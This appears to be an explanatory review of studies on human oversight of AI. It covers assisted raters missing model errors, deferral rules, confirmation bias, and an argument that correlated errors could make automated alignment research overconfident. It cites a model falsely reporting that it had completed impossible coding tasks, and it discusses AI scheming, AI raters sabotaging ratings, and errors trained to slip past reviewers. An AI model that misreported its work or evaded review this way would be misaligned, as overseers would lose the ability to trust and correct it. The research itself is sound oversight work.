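Shi and colleagues tested assistance on 3,957 questions from eight collections that resemble the work of overseeing AI. Raters had to decide, for example, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and counted the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

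People working alone were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, while on 15.5% Sonnet was right and people were wrong. Anyone who could always pick the right side of a disagreement would score 78.0%.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have been a less useful check on Sonnet than people were, because its errors were more like Sonnet's. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and the models'. Gemini was more accurate than people overall, but people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight collections.

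Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a reason for each. Raters saw these in random order and weren't shown how confident Sonnet was. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could change.

| | Sonnet's proposed answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
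| People's accuracy on all questions, alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With assistance | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong, alone | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| With assistance | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where that model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people became much worse at correcting the model. With Sonnet's help, the share of all questions on which people were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. A developer who measured only raters' overall accuracy would miss this. On detailed plans that a robot should have refused, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

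Raters often overlooked a correct answer that was on the screen. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about users' preferences. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

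In one case, a user asked whether any studies had found that music has bad effects on hormones. Two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had seen. The user preferred that reply, as did all three raters who worked alone. Both models criticised the mention of the film as irrelevant, and all six raters assisted by the models chose the other reply. The criticism was understandable, because neither the raters nor the models could see the earlier conversation, but it left no disagreement among the assisted raters that might have made a developer check the case.

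Deferral recovered little of the lost opportunity. The researchers tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and source of answers, each with several rules for choosing between the person and the model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. A single rule applied across all the question sets gained at most 1.3 points over the model alone.

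The rules failed most often on safety questions. Three of them, including two that used the question's content instead of confidence, all missed the same 59% or so of useful human corrections in the robot, deception and sabotage collections. In the other five collections, all three missed the same 3% to 4% only. Sonnet gave completely consistent wrong answers on some unsafe robot plans, which led one of the rules to block 39 human corrections.

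The comparison with unassisted raters is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give, because the researchers have no record of assigning people to the conditions at random. The assistants also had no web search on factual questions, whereas the models used for comparison did, which may help explain why Sonnet's assistance lowered accuracy by 26.3 points in one factual collection. Still, the loss of corrections appeared with two models and two forms of assistance.

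### Why the two studies differ

Jain and colleagues found that deferral improved results and that assistance improved them further, whereas Shi and colleagues found almost no gain from deferral and a loss of useful corrections. Several differences in study design could explain why the findings differ.

| | Jain and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A realistic sample of sentences from a chatbot's answers | Collections on which a test model scored below 70% |
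| AI alone | 87.7% | 65.3% (Sonnet) |
| Majority or most common human answer | 80.6% | 62.5% |
| Main measure of AI confidence | Agreement among up to 50 runs | Agreement among five runs, or the model's stated confidence |
| Test of deferral | The sentences used to choose the threshold | Questions kept separate from those used to fit the rules |
| Evidence without an answer | Tested | Not tested |

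Deferring to people is useful only if something identifies the cases where they do better than the AI. Low AI confidence identified these cases well in fact-checking. In the later study, a single confidence threshold could not suit both cultural knowledge and reasoning puzzles. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people were right in more of the disagreements about cultural knowledge (33 to 17), but Sonnet was right in more of those about reasoning puzzles (17 to 11).

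The tasks may also limit how an AI can help raters. An AI can find a web page that confirms or contradicts a factual claim, and a rater can read the page. But evidence that a message is deceptive may be much harder to separate from someone's opinion of the message.

The findings on assistance are easier to reconcile, because in both studies people who saw the AI's proposed answers became worse at catching its mistakes. The form of assistance that avoided this in fact-checking was quotations without a verdict. Shi and colleagues did not test this form, but they recommend it as a starting point for further work.

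### When checking makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Giving raters evidence may not be enough if they already know the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. The questions concerned medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about them. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

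In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with an OpenAI model that had answered exactly three correctly when asked directly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading them had no reliable effect on overall accuracy, but it made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

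In the second, much more demanding experiment, the researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received guiding questions for their research, written by GPT-4. People with the guiding questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, so the guidance did not help. Experts judged that only about 40% of the guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

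After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the group that earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, although its conclusion could still be wrong.

Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who checks them and finds no contradiction has some reason to trust the answer more. Participants did move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. But the checking was disappointing as a method of oversight, because 20 minutes per question left people about as accurate as if they had simply accepted GPT-4's answers. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without an AI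 answer also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Such a small group is weak evidence, but the result is a reason to test whether raters should see the AI's answer at all.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging 2022 study, in which people talking to an AI did better than people or the AI alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. The researchers suspect that participants often succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the AI's answer to the rest. That strategy will become less useful as models learn the facts that people used to supply.

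### The case for AI raters and critics

If AI assistance makes raters copy the AI, developers could let the AI do the rating. In the fact-checking study, this would have led to fewer mistakes on average, since people who rated every sentence scored below the AI's 87.7% even with assistance. The deferral rule left about 85% of the sentences to the AI. If developers required a human rating for every answer, the labels would contain more errors.

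AI critics have also had some success. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code, did better than individual people, although people working with it did no better than it did alone. Debate between two AIs has helped human judges when the AIs had information that the judges lacked, but has helped little otherwise. In Constitutional AI, people write the rules and an AI applies them to individual answers, which avoids the inconsistency and fatigue of thousands of separate human ratings.

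Jain and colleagues give three reasons for keeping people involved. People and AI have different weaknesses, so it would be harder for a model in training to exploit both. Human values also change, and only people can say what they want in a new situation. Finally, a sufficiently capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings. The first reason has the best experimental support here, since people's errors resembled Sonnet's less than Gemini's errors did. The third is a precaution about future systems, which these experiments did not test.

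AI raters also depend on human judgement. DeepMind's fact-checker learned from examples written by people, and the researchers measured its accuracy against other people's verdicts. If both groups made the same mistake, the fact-checker could learn it and still be scored as fully accurate.

### Correlated errors in automated alignment research

Some developers hope that AI agents will eventually do much of the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, argues that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

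They consider a series of AI systems in which each helps to estimate the probability that the next is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers cannot safely deploy a dangerous system just to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. It is difficult to judge how much this evidence shows, and there may be no expert consensus to check the judgement against.

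One problem is correlation neglect. Suppose the odds that a new system is scheming start even, and each of ten research papers halves them. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption and together provide no more evidence than one, the probability is still 33%. An assessment that treated these papers as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper described its own uncertainty correctly.

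Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to be more correlated than research by people, because copies of one model share training and internal settings. The agents may also produce too many papers for anyone to trace all the connections between them. Human reviewers also share biases, so adding more reviewers would not necessarily help.

Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 45 of the obvious mistakes but only 5 of the subtle ones. Of the 50 that get through, 45 are subtle. If developers then train the agent to produce work that reviewers approve of, the obvious mistakes will disappear much faster than the subtle ones, and reviewers will miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

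Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make some errors unlike any that people make. An agent might include "scheming" in a test file's name, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. This seems compatible with the finding that people are useful because their errors differ from a model's. A different way of thinking helps only if the reviewer examines the part of the work that contains the mistake, and thousands of pages of plausible research make that less likely.

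In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because one overconfident assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. Existing methods of scalable oversight do not fully solve the problem. Most break a hard question into easier ones, but assume that a person can judge each part correctly and that the answers are easy to combine. Neither assumption is likely to be true when the parts are uncertain and depend on one another.

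The paper presents an argument and does not test whether agents' errors become harder to detect in this way. It cites current failures, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29% of samples that it had completed impossible coding tasks, but acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The size of the problem also depends on how many separate pieces of evidence an assessment needs, since a single decisive experiment would leave little to combine.

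Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments. In one, non-experts would use AI assistance on problems that experts can already solve, so researchers could tell when the assistance misled the non-experts. In another, one team would instruct an AI to hide errors in a set of research papers, and a second team with AI assistance would try to find them. The hidden errors would have to include kinds that experts often miss, or the experiment would make review look more reliable than it is.
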